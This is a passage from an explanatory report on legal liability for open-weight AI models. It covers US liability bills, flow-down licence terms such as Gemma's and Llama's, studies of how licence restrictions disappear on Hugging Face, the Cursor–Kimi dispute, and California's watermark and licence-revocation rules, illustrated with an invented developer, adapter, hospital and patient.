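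Gabriel Weil, a law professor, takes the case for developer liability further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues for strict liability for harms from advanced AI, and for punitive damages in cases that came close to something much worse. No company could pay compensation after a catastrophe, so he thinks courts have to make developers pay for the risk earlier, in smaller cases. Supporters of open release would object that this could stop some companies from publishing their models, though Weil's supporters could answer that a developer unwilling to pay for the harm its release causes probably shouldn't publish.

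*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, warns that liability for what others do with a model would weigh most heavily on open developers, who cannot monitor or restrict its use. It says open models increase competition, speed up innovation and improve transparency. Most of these benefits go to the public rather than the developer, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm may withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. The paper also argues that policymakers should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a web search.

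The two sides disagree most about what effect liability would have after a model's release. Shavell's reasoning supports making a solvent company pay if it can supervise the insolvent one, as a developer can when adapters use its hosted service. With anonymous downloads, the developer can't choose its adapters or check their work, so liability would affect only its testing and its decision to publish. Requiring adapters to carry insurance in dangerous fields such as medicine seems a more direct way to make them careful, and it would also compensate injured patients. An insurance requirement wouldn't work against thieves or anonymous hobbyists, and victims with nobody else to sue have the strongest reason to want the developer to pay.

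A different answer is needed when nobody can tell who introduced the fault. Hilbert compares these cases with Superfund, the American hazardous waste cleanup law, under which one company can have to pay the entire cost if the harm can't be divided among those responsible. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he also proposes a rebuttable presumption under which, when foreseeable harm occurs, companies would have to show that they took adequate care. This seems fairer to developers than the Superfund rule, because a developer that kept good test records could defend itself.

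### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have proposed bills with several different answers to the same question. None is known to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of express warranties, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A company or person using the system would be liable as a developer if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. In the example, the patient would have a clearer claim against the adapter, which changed the model and supplied the tool. The hospital would probably not be liable as a developer for using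 the tool for triage, since that was its intended use. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would help people harmed by a foreign open-weight model.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill around the start of October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Their AI Agent Accountability Act covers hacking. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it did not implement reasonable safeguards despite knowing, or having reason to know, that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either one.

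For published weights, the outcome would depend on what "reasonable" means. Safeguards that a stranger can remove in an afternoon might satisfy the bill because nobody knows how to make better ones, or they might fall short of it because the developer could have kept the weights private. The bill wouldn't help the patient, because a bad ranking isn't hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Its effect on copies run by others would depend on whether an agent still counts as the developer's once it runs on another company's machines.

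The fourth proposal comes from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Its text was still unpublished in mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reports that the bill would require companies to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. That power could matter a great deal for open weights because nobody can withdraw them after release. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

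| Proposal | Developer | Operator | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability to injured people | Liable like a developer after a substantial modification or intentional misuse | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking it had reason to expect | Liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Introduced around 1 October 2026 |
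| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue | The announced aim concerns developers | Draft, 7 October 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care against catastrophic risks, and possible block on release | The reported duty falls on developers | Under negotiation in mid-September 2026 |

The Senate negotiators' draft would also override (pre-empt) state AI laws, which could remove AB 316 and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The patient's claim might survive, depending on the wording, because negligence is a general rule and not a law about AI. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked many patients' tort claims. If the Senate text bans state "requirements" for AI models without expressly preserving tort claims, developers could argue that it blocks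 the patient's lawsuit too. If courts agreed, the patient would have no claim against the developer, because the federal duty replacing negligence is aimed at catastrophes and doesn't compensate individuals.

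## Open-weight licences that pass restrictions on to the next holder

A developer can attach a licence to the model weights it publishes, even though it can't choose who downloads them. Some licences forbid certain uses and include a flow-down term, which requires each holder to impose the same rules on the next. In the invented example, the rules would pass from the developer to the adapter and then to the hospital.

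Most popular models have no such term. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy, which is a developer's list of forbidden uses, while 286 used MIT or Apache 2.0, two standard open-source licences that allow any use.

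### What the licences require

| Licence | Limits on use | Must the holder pass them on? | Who protects whom from claims | What ends the licence | Must the holder then delete the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Only the notice and licence text | Nobody | Nothing stated | No |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Only the notices and licence text | A redistributor that offers its own warranty protects the original contributors | A patent lawsuit ends the patent rights only | No |
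| OpenRAIL, as used for Stable Diffusion | Yes | Yes, in an enforceable agreement | As in Apache 2.0 | The developer may restrict use after a breach | Not stated |
| Google's Gemma terms | Yes | Yes, in an enforceable agreement | Nobody | Google may end it after any breach | Yes |
| Meta's Llama licence | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the agreement | The holder protects Meta | Meta may end it after any breach | Yes |

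The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences impose few conditions. Anyone who redistributes the model must keep the copyright notice and the licence text, and the developer disclaims warranties and limits its liability. Some developers try to add restrictions outside the licence. The Chinese company Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy on its website. Chae and colleagues report that neither the models' documentation nor their licence mentions the policy, and argue that such a policy conflicts with a licence that has already granted broad, unconditional rights.

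OpenRAIL is a family of licences that combine free access with "responsible AI" restrictions. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces the text of one version, which requires anyone who distributes the model, or a model derived from it, to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in any agreement covering it and to give recipients a copy of the licence. In late September 2022, 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By 2025, the wider family of responsible AI licences covered 12.1% of models, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), though the two studies may not have counted in the same way.

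Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* contain almost the same flow-down clause. They ban unlawful use and anything on a separate list of prohibited uses. They apply to people who got the model from somebody else and to companies that offer it as an online service without handing over the weights. They also cover new models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. Google last changed the terms on 1 April 2026. They no longer cover the whole Gemma family, because Gemma 4 has its own licence.

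Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires every user to follow the company's use policy and distributors to include a notice naming the licence. The Llama 2 version required anyone who passed the model on to supply a copy of the whole agreement, but did not ask them to write the restrictions into their own contracts. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a summary of the Llama 3 terms, licensees must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. A licensee that sues Meta for intellectual property infringement loses the licence automatically.

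Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, but it exempts end users of products containing those models. An American company could therefore adapt Llama 4 and sell the resulting tool to a hospital in Spain, but a Spanish company could not build the same tool. To pass the AI Act's provider duties to somebody else, a developer must clearly rule out use in the EU. Meta would have difficulty claiming it had done so, because the policy allows EU customers to use such products.

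Some custom conditions concern branding rather than safety. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its 2026 model Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) specifies that the revenue figure is monthly, which is equivalent to $240 million a year.

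### Has the next holder agreed to anything?

A licence can bind people through contract or copyright. A contract binds only people who have agreed to it. Google tries to meet this requirement by stating in its terms that anyone who uses Gemma accepts them. American courts have generally been sceptical of online terms that users had no proper chance to see. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that were available only through a link on the retailer's website.

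The adapter in the example probably saw the licence on the download page. The hospital bought a finished tool and may never have heard of the developer. If the adapter left the restrictions out of the sales contract, it broke its promise to the developer, but the hospital never agreed to them. If the adapter included them, the hospital made its promise to the adapter, and the developer would have to persuade a court that it could enforce a contract between two other parties.

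Copyright would solve this problem, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, whether or not they have signed anything. A licence grants that permission on conditions. A holder who breaks a condition infringes copyright, and the owner can ask a court to stop them. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court accepted that the conditions of an open-source software licence could be enforced this way. American courts have also treated loading a program into a computer's memory as making a copy, so even running a model without permission might infringe.

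But no court has settled whether copyright protects weights. Copyright requires a human author. Source code qualifies because people write it, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model, so Chae and colleagues think protection is unlikely. A developer could reply that its staff acted as authors by choosing the data and the training objectives and correcting the results. However, copyright protects what somebody has expressed, not the work that went into producing it. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, whom Chae and colleagues cite, made the doubt about copyright protection a central part of their 2025 article on the "mirage" of AI terms of use.

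If copyright doesn't protect weights, the restrictions are only a contract. Someone who gets a copy from a file-sharing site and never agrees to the terms may owe the developer nothing. Trade secret law doesn't protect a published model, because publishing it ends the secrecy. It could still help with stolen weights if the developer had kept them confidential and can find the thief.

### What happens when the licence ends

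Even a developer with a valid claim has to find the person who broke the terms. Developers of published weights can't trace misuse to a source, as Tse and colleagues point out, so they usually have to rely on someone else to notice it.

Once the developer finds the breach, it can end the licence. The Llama licence, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, then requires the former licensee to "delete and cease use" of the materials. Google's terms extend this requirement to every model derived from Gemma. The model still works after the licence ends, however, and the developer has no way to check whether anybody deleted it. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which could work for a copy on a cooperating cloud company's machines but not for a file on a stranger's hard drive.

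The duty to delete also applies only to the company whose licence has ended. Google's terms require that company to delete the copies "in your possession or control". If Google ended the adapter's licence, the adapter would have to destroy its own copies and stop selling the tool, but the hospital would still possess the copy on its servers. The terms do not say that a customer's rights end when its supplier's do. The hospital could argue that it made its own agreement with Google by using the model, and that it has done nothing wrong.

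The licences leave a bigger gap for the developer in our example, which has discovered a fault in its model. Google and Meta can end a licence when the holder breaches it, but unknowingly running a faulty model is not a breach, so neither licence gives the developer a right to recall the model. The original Stable Diffusion licence came closer, because holders were to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but a holder who ignored this would be no easier to find than any other. California now requires developers to revoke licences in certain cases, which gives them a ground for revocation that these contracts lack.

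### How often the restrictions disappear

Several research teams have used public data from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub to study what happens to licence terms as models spread.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how licences carry over from models to applications. It collected licence information on more than 1.6 million models and found 136,375 GitHub projects with code that loaded one of 6,999 popular models. The licences conflicted in 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, which usually restricts use, and the project had a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind.

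These figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a conflict. When they applied the compatibility rules behind the EU's licensing tool to the same links, the rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%, and to 1.1% with the rules from an earlier academic study. The researchers correctly say that those two sets of rules miss the special requirements of AI licences. But in their own rules they assume that an application must repeat the model's terms, and many of these projects probably contain no weights. A short Python program can name a model and download it from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. The user then gets the weights from the original page, with the original licence, and the MIT label on the project may cover only the programmer's own code. The study is better evidence that programmers rarely mention the terms than that a third of them break the law.

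The duty to pass on restrictions is much clearer when someone uploads a changed version of somebody else's model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the licence had changed in 14.98% of 320,065 such cases, or about 48,000, usually from a stricter licence to a looser one. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms require the restrictions to stay. The 14.98% includes lawful changes, such as from a permissive licence to a stricter one, so it is not the share of restrictions that disappeared.

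Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than about legal enforcement. Carelessness is another possible explanation. In the same study, they found that derived models had descriptions about half as long as the originals', and that about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing phrases like "automatically generated". People who upload models this way may not be thinking about the licence. The shorter descriptions can also omit safety information, such as a developer's warning about medical use.

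The results for permissive licences support the carelessness explanation, since nobody has much reason to evade a licence that asks only for a notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) did not include the full licence text. Even when a model did have the right text and notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) kept the notice, though some of those applications may also have contained no weights. A developer disclaims warranties and limits its liability in the licence text, so the next user of a model that has only the label "MIT" may not see the terms the developer is relying on.

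### The terms still matter to companies that can be found

The weaknesses described so far matter most when the user is anonymous. A well-known company has a legal department and assets that a court can reach. It usually downloads models from official pages, so it will struggle to claim that it never saw the terms, and its customers and investors may ask about them. A developer can therefore influence such a company without being certain to win in court.

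Some users obey these terms. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), a study of a Gemma model, provides instructions for recreating its data instead of the data itself, because data taken directly from the weights would have counted as a derivative under Google's terms. Big hosting companies also pass on the terms. Databricks, which runs models for business customers, publishes a table linking each model to its licence and use policy, and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site without proving anything in court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that its staff have cited the terms of the underlying licence when explaining a takedown.

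In 2024, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the large telecoms company Orange for ignoring the terms of the GPL, an open-source licence that requires people to share their modified code. That case concerned ordinary software, where copyright is much less doubtful than it is for model weights.

Larger organisations do not always comply, however. Jewitt and colleagues also checked 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, and only seven (1.5%) included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Most of the failures were companies not documenting their own releases, which is less serious than breaking someone else's terms, but they suggest that licences get little attention even in organisations with lawyers.

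### Cursor and Kimi

The best-known dispute of 2026 involved Cursor, a large company that makes a popular AI coding tool, and a model with a very mild restriction. In March, Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5.

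Moonshot's own staff seem to have been surprised. They found that the two models' tokenizers, which split text into fragments, were identical, and publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell about the licence and payment, BestHub reports. The posts soon disappeared. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor. DeepakNess' *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* quotes the account's note that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

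It is unclear whether Cursor broke the public licence. BestHub argues that Cursor must have passed the threshold for displaying Kimi's name because investors valued it at $29.3 billion, but the threshold depends on users and revenue, not valuation. The partnership may also have replaced the public terms, in which case Cursor would not have needed to display the name. No court considered the question.

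This case gives supporters of licences some comfort, because Cursor was too visible to hide where its model came from and admitted the connection within days. But public embarrassment and a separate commercial arrangement resolved the dispute, and the licence terms required only a credit. A small company with a less closely watched product might never have been noticed. The arrangement also ran through a known hosting company, which gives a developer much more influence than it has over a download. Moonshot apparently lost little, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor went on to use Kimi K2.5 for its next model.

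The dispute also revealed that Cursor may be a rare real example of an adapter that exceeds the EU's one-third compute threshold. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the original model and the rest came from Cursor's own training, which would be about three times the compute used for Kimi K2.5. If those figures are right and Cursor offers the model in the EU, it is probably the provider of a general-purpose model there, regardless of its agreement with Moonshot.

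### The adapter, the hospital and the patient

Suppose the developer in the example had published its weights under Apache 2.0. The adapter could build the triage and recruitment tool without asking anyone, as long as it kept the notices. The hospital would have no duties under the licence unless it passed the tool on. When the developer discovered the fault, it would have no contractual way to make either of them act.

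Under terms like Gemma's, the adapter would have to write the use restrictions into its contract with the hospital, supply a copy of the terms and mark the files it had changed. Emergency triage would probably be allowed, because Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans the "illegal or unlicensed" practice of medicine and a hospital's doctors have licences. Google's specialised health models have their own *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which also require the next holder to accept the restrictions. Triage might not be allowed under another licence. Chae and colleagues list medical uses among those that Stable Diffusion's licence restricts, so an adapter would need to check the wording of each licence.

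By unlawfully rejecting the job applicant, the hospital arguably used the model in violation of the law, which is a breach of terms like Gemma's. The developer could then end the hospital's licence and demand that it delete the tool. The faulty ranking that injured the patient does not breach the terms, so the developer could not demand deletion over it, even though the fault endangers patients. Even in the hiring case, the hospital could dispute that it had ever agreed to the terms.

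Under a licence like Meta's, the adapter would also have promised to cover any damages the patient won from the developer. That promise would be worth little if the adapter were bankrupt, as in the earlier example of a $10 million award. The developer might then seek repayment from the hospital, which also used the model, but a court would have to accept that the hospital had promised to indemnify a company it had never dealt with. When businesses negotiate their indemnities, by contrast, they know who has promised what.

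None of this reduces what the patient can claim. The patient didn't accept the licence, and Google's limit on liability covers only what it owes "to you", the user of the model. The EU's Product Liability Directive overrides such limits anyway, and the 1998 Restatement contains a similar rule for injuries caused by defective new products.

The licence can't make the developer or the adapter pay the patient either, and it doesn't require the developer to warn anyone about a fault. But if the developer's licence banned medical use and the adapter ignored the ban, the patient could cite this as evidence that the adapter was careless. In the claim against the developer, the ban would help and hurt the developer in the same way as a warning against medical use.

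## California's duty to revoke a model licence

A developer can normally choose whether to end a licence after a breach. A 2024 California law removed this choice in one situation. Developers of large image, video and audio generators have to put a hidden mark in what their systems produce, and a developer that learned a licensee had disabled the marking had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but since 30 September 2026 a developer has been able to send the licensee a notice instead.

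The law does not require marks in text, so it doesn't affect the hospital tool in the invented example. But suppose the same developer also publishes the weights of an image generator, and an adapter downloads them and removes the marking.

### What the mark is for

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes a three-step plan against deepfakes: label AI-generated content, label much of the genuine content, and display the labels online. It cites a fraud in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25.6 million after its staff joined a video call with fake versions of their colleagues.

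The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, requires a *latent disclosure*, a mark that software can detect but a viewer doesn't notice. The mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free tool that finds the mark.

A mark can be metadata attached to the file or a watermark in the image or sound itself. The Assembly committee admits that the technology and its protection are immature. Taking a screenshot or compressing a file can strip a watermark, and someone can discredit a real photograph by running it through a generator that adds one.

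Anyone who holds a model's weights can stop it from marking its images. If a separate program adds the mark after the model has made the image, the holder can leave that program out. If the developer trained the watermark into the weights, the holder may be able to remove it by fine-tuning. The Act requires a mark that is extremely difficult to remove from an image, but this doesn't help if the image never had one. The rules on licensees are meant to deal with that problem.

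### The 96-hour rule

The 2024 Act covered providers whose generative AI systems had more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and were publicly accessible in California. If such a provider licensed its system to somebody else:

1. It had to require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to include the hidden mark.
2. If it knew that the licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer do this, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change.
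3. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

A provider that breaks the Act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that missed the revocation deadline by 30 days would have owed $150,000. The penalty would have reached $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, after 200 days. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect the penalty.

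The Act let the same officials seek an injunction (a court order to stop) against a licensee that kept using the system, and recover their legal fees. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, may have added a penalty. It changed the main penalty clause from "a covered provider that violates this chapter" to "a violator of this chapter", and a licensee that ignores the revocation is arguably a violator. But the Act has a separate clause on remedies against licensees, so the penalty might not apply to them. If it does, a licensee might owe $5,000 only once, because the daily rule does not mention licensees. None of this money goes to the person shown in a deepfake.

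The rule could work only if the developer had the power to revoke its licence. Apache 2.0 grants "irrevocable" copyright permission, so a developer that had used it could not comply without breaking its promise to the licensee, and a court might find that the revocation had no effect.

When Governor Newsom signed AB 853 in October 2025, he asked the legislature to address questions about the Act's technical feasibility in 2026, according to the law firm O'Melveny. AB 853 also delayed the whole Act from January to August 2026, which left time for a new bill, SB 1000.

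### The dispute over irrevocable licences

The June 2026 draft of SB 1000 kept compulsory revocation and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. It required providers to include a licence term allowing them to end a licensee's permission if the licensee made the system non-compliant. It also removed the 1-million-user threshold, so the rules would apply to a student who published an image model as well as to a large company.

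The draft also made concessions by applying only when the licensee was "identifiable" and by stating that a provider did not have to monitor or investigate what licensees did. The Assembly committee said the new wording was meant to fit common licensing practices.

Some companies still thought the duty conflicted with open-source licences. In late June, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can safely build on each other's work. If developers had to revoke them, companies further along the supply chain could not be sure of keeping the components they used. They also considered revocation unnecessary, because the law already covered anyone who modified a system and deployed it.

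This last argument works for an adapter that runs a public image website, at least once the user threshold no longer applies. It works less well for a company that strips the marking and uses the model privately, for example to make fake celebrity endorsements. That company's system isn't publicly accessible, so the company isn't a covered provider, and only the rules on licensees would apply to it.

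The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that defends free software, thought the coalition was wrong about both the law and the licences. Its case came from Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, who made several arguments:

- The widely used generative AI systems are not open source, because they depend on secret software running on company servers. GitHub had not named a single open-source system that the law would obstruct.
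- Permissive licences such as MIT let people add terms. A developer could publish its model under MIT with an extra term that satisfied California.
- Share-alike licences such as the GPL already allow for conflicts with other laws. Under section 12 of GPL version 3, anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation must stop distributing the software.

The first argument is weak for image models, because Black Forest Labs has published the weights of one, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0. A template letter to legislators from the Software Freedom Conservancy says, more carefully, that none of the companies has released an "end-to-end" generative AI system under an open-source licence. That may be true if an open-source system has to include its training data and code. But Apache 2.0 is just as irrevocable when it covers only the weights.

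As Kühn points out, a developer could choose different terms for its next model. But a licence with a revocation clause would not give the assurance people expect from the MIT licence, and the new terms would not affect copies people already hold under the old ones.

His reading of the GPL also seems correct for distributed copies, but it resolves the conflict by stopping distribution, which is the kind of disruption the coalition feared. Because the clause deals with passing on copies, an adapter that ran a stripped model only on its own machines could argue that it had not broken the GPL, which allows people to modify software for their own use.

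WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, knew of the coalition's letter but had a different concern about the clause on licensees. It proposed that a licensed system making a minor change to an already marked image, such as cropping it, should have to produce an updated mark linked to the original.

The coalition wanted California to follow the EU, whose AI Act also requires providers of image generators to mark what their systems produce. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover this duty, so an adapter that offers a stripped image generator in the EU under its own name is responsible for the missing marks. The two laws differ in what the original developer owes. According to GitHub, the EU's code of practice on transparency lets open-source developers meet their responsibilities to later users by describing good practice in the documentation.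 GitHub had an interest in presenting the code this way, but the AI Act has no rule that makes a developer revoke a licence. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the working group behind the code, who called the two sets of marking rules "aligned". That may be fair for the marks, but it leaves out California's 96-hour rule for revoking licences.

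### What the final law requires

SB 1000 took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the enacted version, which dropped the duty to revoke a licence.

| | SB 942, August–September 2026 | SB 1000 draft, July 2026 | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any size | Any size |
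| What the provider does when it licenses a system | Requires the licensee by contract to keep the marking working | Requires compliance and reserves the right to end the licence | Tells the licensee about its legal duties |
| What it does on learning of a non-compliant change | Revokes within 96 hours | Ends the permission within 72 hours | Ends the permission or sends a notice within 72 hours |
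| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, including copies and modified versions | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, then report back |
| Report to the attorney general | None | None | Required if the licensee does not report, or reports that it has done neither |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not stated | None | None |

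The coalition won its main point. A developer that has used an irrevocable licence can send a notice instead of revoking the licence. It can also tell licensees about their duties in a separate document, so it doesn't need a special licence term. The adapter keeps its permission under Apache 2.0 but can't lawfully use the version without the marking, just as an open-source licence for a drone's software doesn't permit flying the drone over an airport. If the adapter restores the marking, it can continue using the model.

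The coalition did not get the EU approach as it had described it, because developers still have to act once they know about a violation. The trade group TechNet objected in June that the bill made developers police their customers. The final law partly addresses this objection by giving the licensee its own duty to fix the system and report. But the developer still has to pass on the notice, and may have to report its own customer to the state.

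Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should reflect what a company knows and controls. He points to a California bill on age checks, which lawmakers revised to exclude people who distribute operating systems under licences that allow copying and modification. SB 1000, by contrast, still covers developers of published models, but its duties after release are ones they can carry out without controlling the copy, such as sending an email or filing a report.

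Finding the licensee's address may be harder. The law forbids providers from requiring users to give personal information to access their systems, beyond what is strictly necessary for compliance. A developer might want every downloader's name to send notices, but the law doesn't require it to track downloaders, so it would struggle to show that the names were necessary. As in the EU, privacy rules make it harder to warn people about a faulty copy. A developer that knows less about its users will also have fewer "identifiable" licensees, and so fewer duties.

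Removing the user threshold may matter more than any of this. A small company that modifies an image model and offers it to the public in California is now a covered provider with its own duty to mark images. Systems designed primarily as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak, are exempt until 2029, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). A company that falsely claims this exemption faces a $50,000 penalty, according to Morrison Foerster. In *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected that covering more providers might lead to more court cases.

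### Model-hosting sites from January 2027

Under AB 853, from 1 January 2027 a hosting platform must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required marks. The definition of a hosting platform covers websites and apps that offer a system's source code or weights for download, whether or not they charge. It includes the phrase "by a resident of the state", which doesn't fit the rest of the sentence but probably refers to people downloading in California. The definition sets no minimum size, so the rule could apply to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face and GitHub.

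The law does not expressly require a hosting site to test the models that people upload. The site would presumably know that a model's marking had been removed if the uploader advertised it or the developer sent convincing evidence. SB 1000 doesn't appear to require the developer to tell the site, although this may be the most useful thing the developer can do, because the site can take the file down without going to court.

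The rule is less clear for weights whose marks come from a separate program. A file of weights cannot mark anything by itself, so on a strict reading a site could not host it even if the developer had published the marking program alongside it. A more sensible reading would treat everything the developer published as one system, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

The penalty is again $5,000 per violation. The rule that counts each day as a separate violation names providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices, but not hosting platforms. A site that left a stripped model up for a year could argue that it had committed only one violation, while the state might try to count every download. A cautious site could avoid the argument by requiring uploaders to confirm that their models mark images. Large companies could easily confirm this, but the requirement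 might discourage hobbyists.

### A stripped image model, hour by hour

Suppose the developer published its image generator under Apache 2.0 and told licensees about their duties on the download page. The adapter removes the marking and opens a public website for making images. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a researcher sends the developer proof that identifies the adapter.

| Time | Hours since discovery | What the law requires | The adapter's copy |
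|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 0 | The developer now knows, so its 72 hours begin | Running |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | 72 | The developer must have ended the licence or sent a notice | Running |
| Next Monday, 9 a.m. | 168 | If the notice went out at the last moment, the adapter must have fixed the system or stopped using and sharing it, and reported back | Running unless the adapter has acted |
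| Afterwards | More than 168 | If the adapter has not reported, or admits that it has done neither, the developer must tell the attorney general | Running until the adapter stops it |

Under the 2024 rule, the developer would have had to revoke the licence by 9 a.m. on Friday, and the adapter would then have had to stop. The new procedure can take three days longer, but the developer can shorten it by sending the notice on the first day.

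If the researcher had sent only a rumour, the developer might not "know" anything yet, and it wouldn't have to investigate. But the developer shouldn't rely too heavily on this, because courts sometimes treat a company that deliberately avoids finding out as if it knew.

The developer has met its duty once it has sent the notice and, if necessary, the report. The state can then sue the adapter. The adapter is probably a covered provider because its website is open to the public, so the state can seek $5,000 for each day the site has been producing unmarked images, even before the developer sends its notice.

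A private user of the stripped model is harder to pursue. The Act's clause on injunctions against licensees refers to paragraph (3) of subdivision (c), which contained the 2024 rule on licensees. The July draft moved that rule to subdivision (b). Unless the final law corrected the reference, a licensee could argue that the clause no longer applies to licensees. A judge would probably disregard the drafting mistake, but the licensee could use it to delay the case.

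If the state wins, the court can order the adapter to stop using the model and punish it for contempt if it refuses. The state is in a stronger position than a developer enforcing its licence, because the state doesn't have to prove that copyright protects weights or that the adapter accepted any terms beyond the licence. An order works best against a company with an office in California, since someone abroad might ignore it.

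Even a successful case won't mark the images that the adapter's customers have already made. If the adapter also uploaded the stripped weights, a hosting site can remove them, but people who downloaded them will still have copies. The developer has a duty to notify those people only if it knows who they are and knows that their copies don't mark images. If someone stole the weights before the developer published them, the thief is not a licensee, so the 72-hour rule doesn't apply. A thief who opened a public image site would still be breaking the marking rule as a provider.

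## Indemnities in commercial contracts, and Colorado's limits on them

A company that pays for an AI model has a contract with a supplier it can identify and sue. The supplier and the customer usually indemnify each other in that contract. But AI suppliers mostly promise to cover claims that their models copied somebody's work, which would not help the adapter or the hospital in the invented example when the injured patient sues. The customer's promise to the supplier can be much broader.

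Colorado has limited such promises for discrimination claims. From 1 January 2027, neither the company that supplies a decision-making tool nor the organisation that uses it can rely on a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. This affects the rejected job applicant's claim, but not the patient's.

### What the supplier covers

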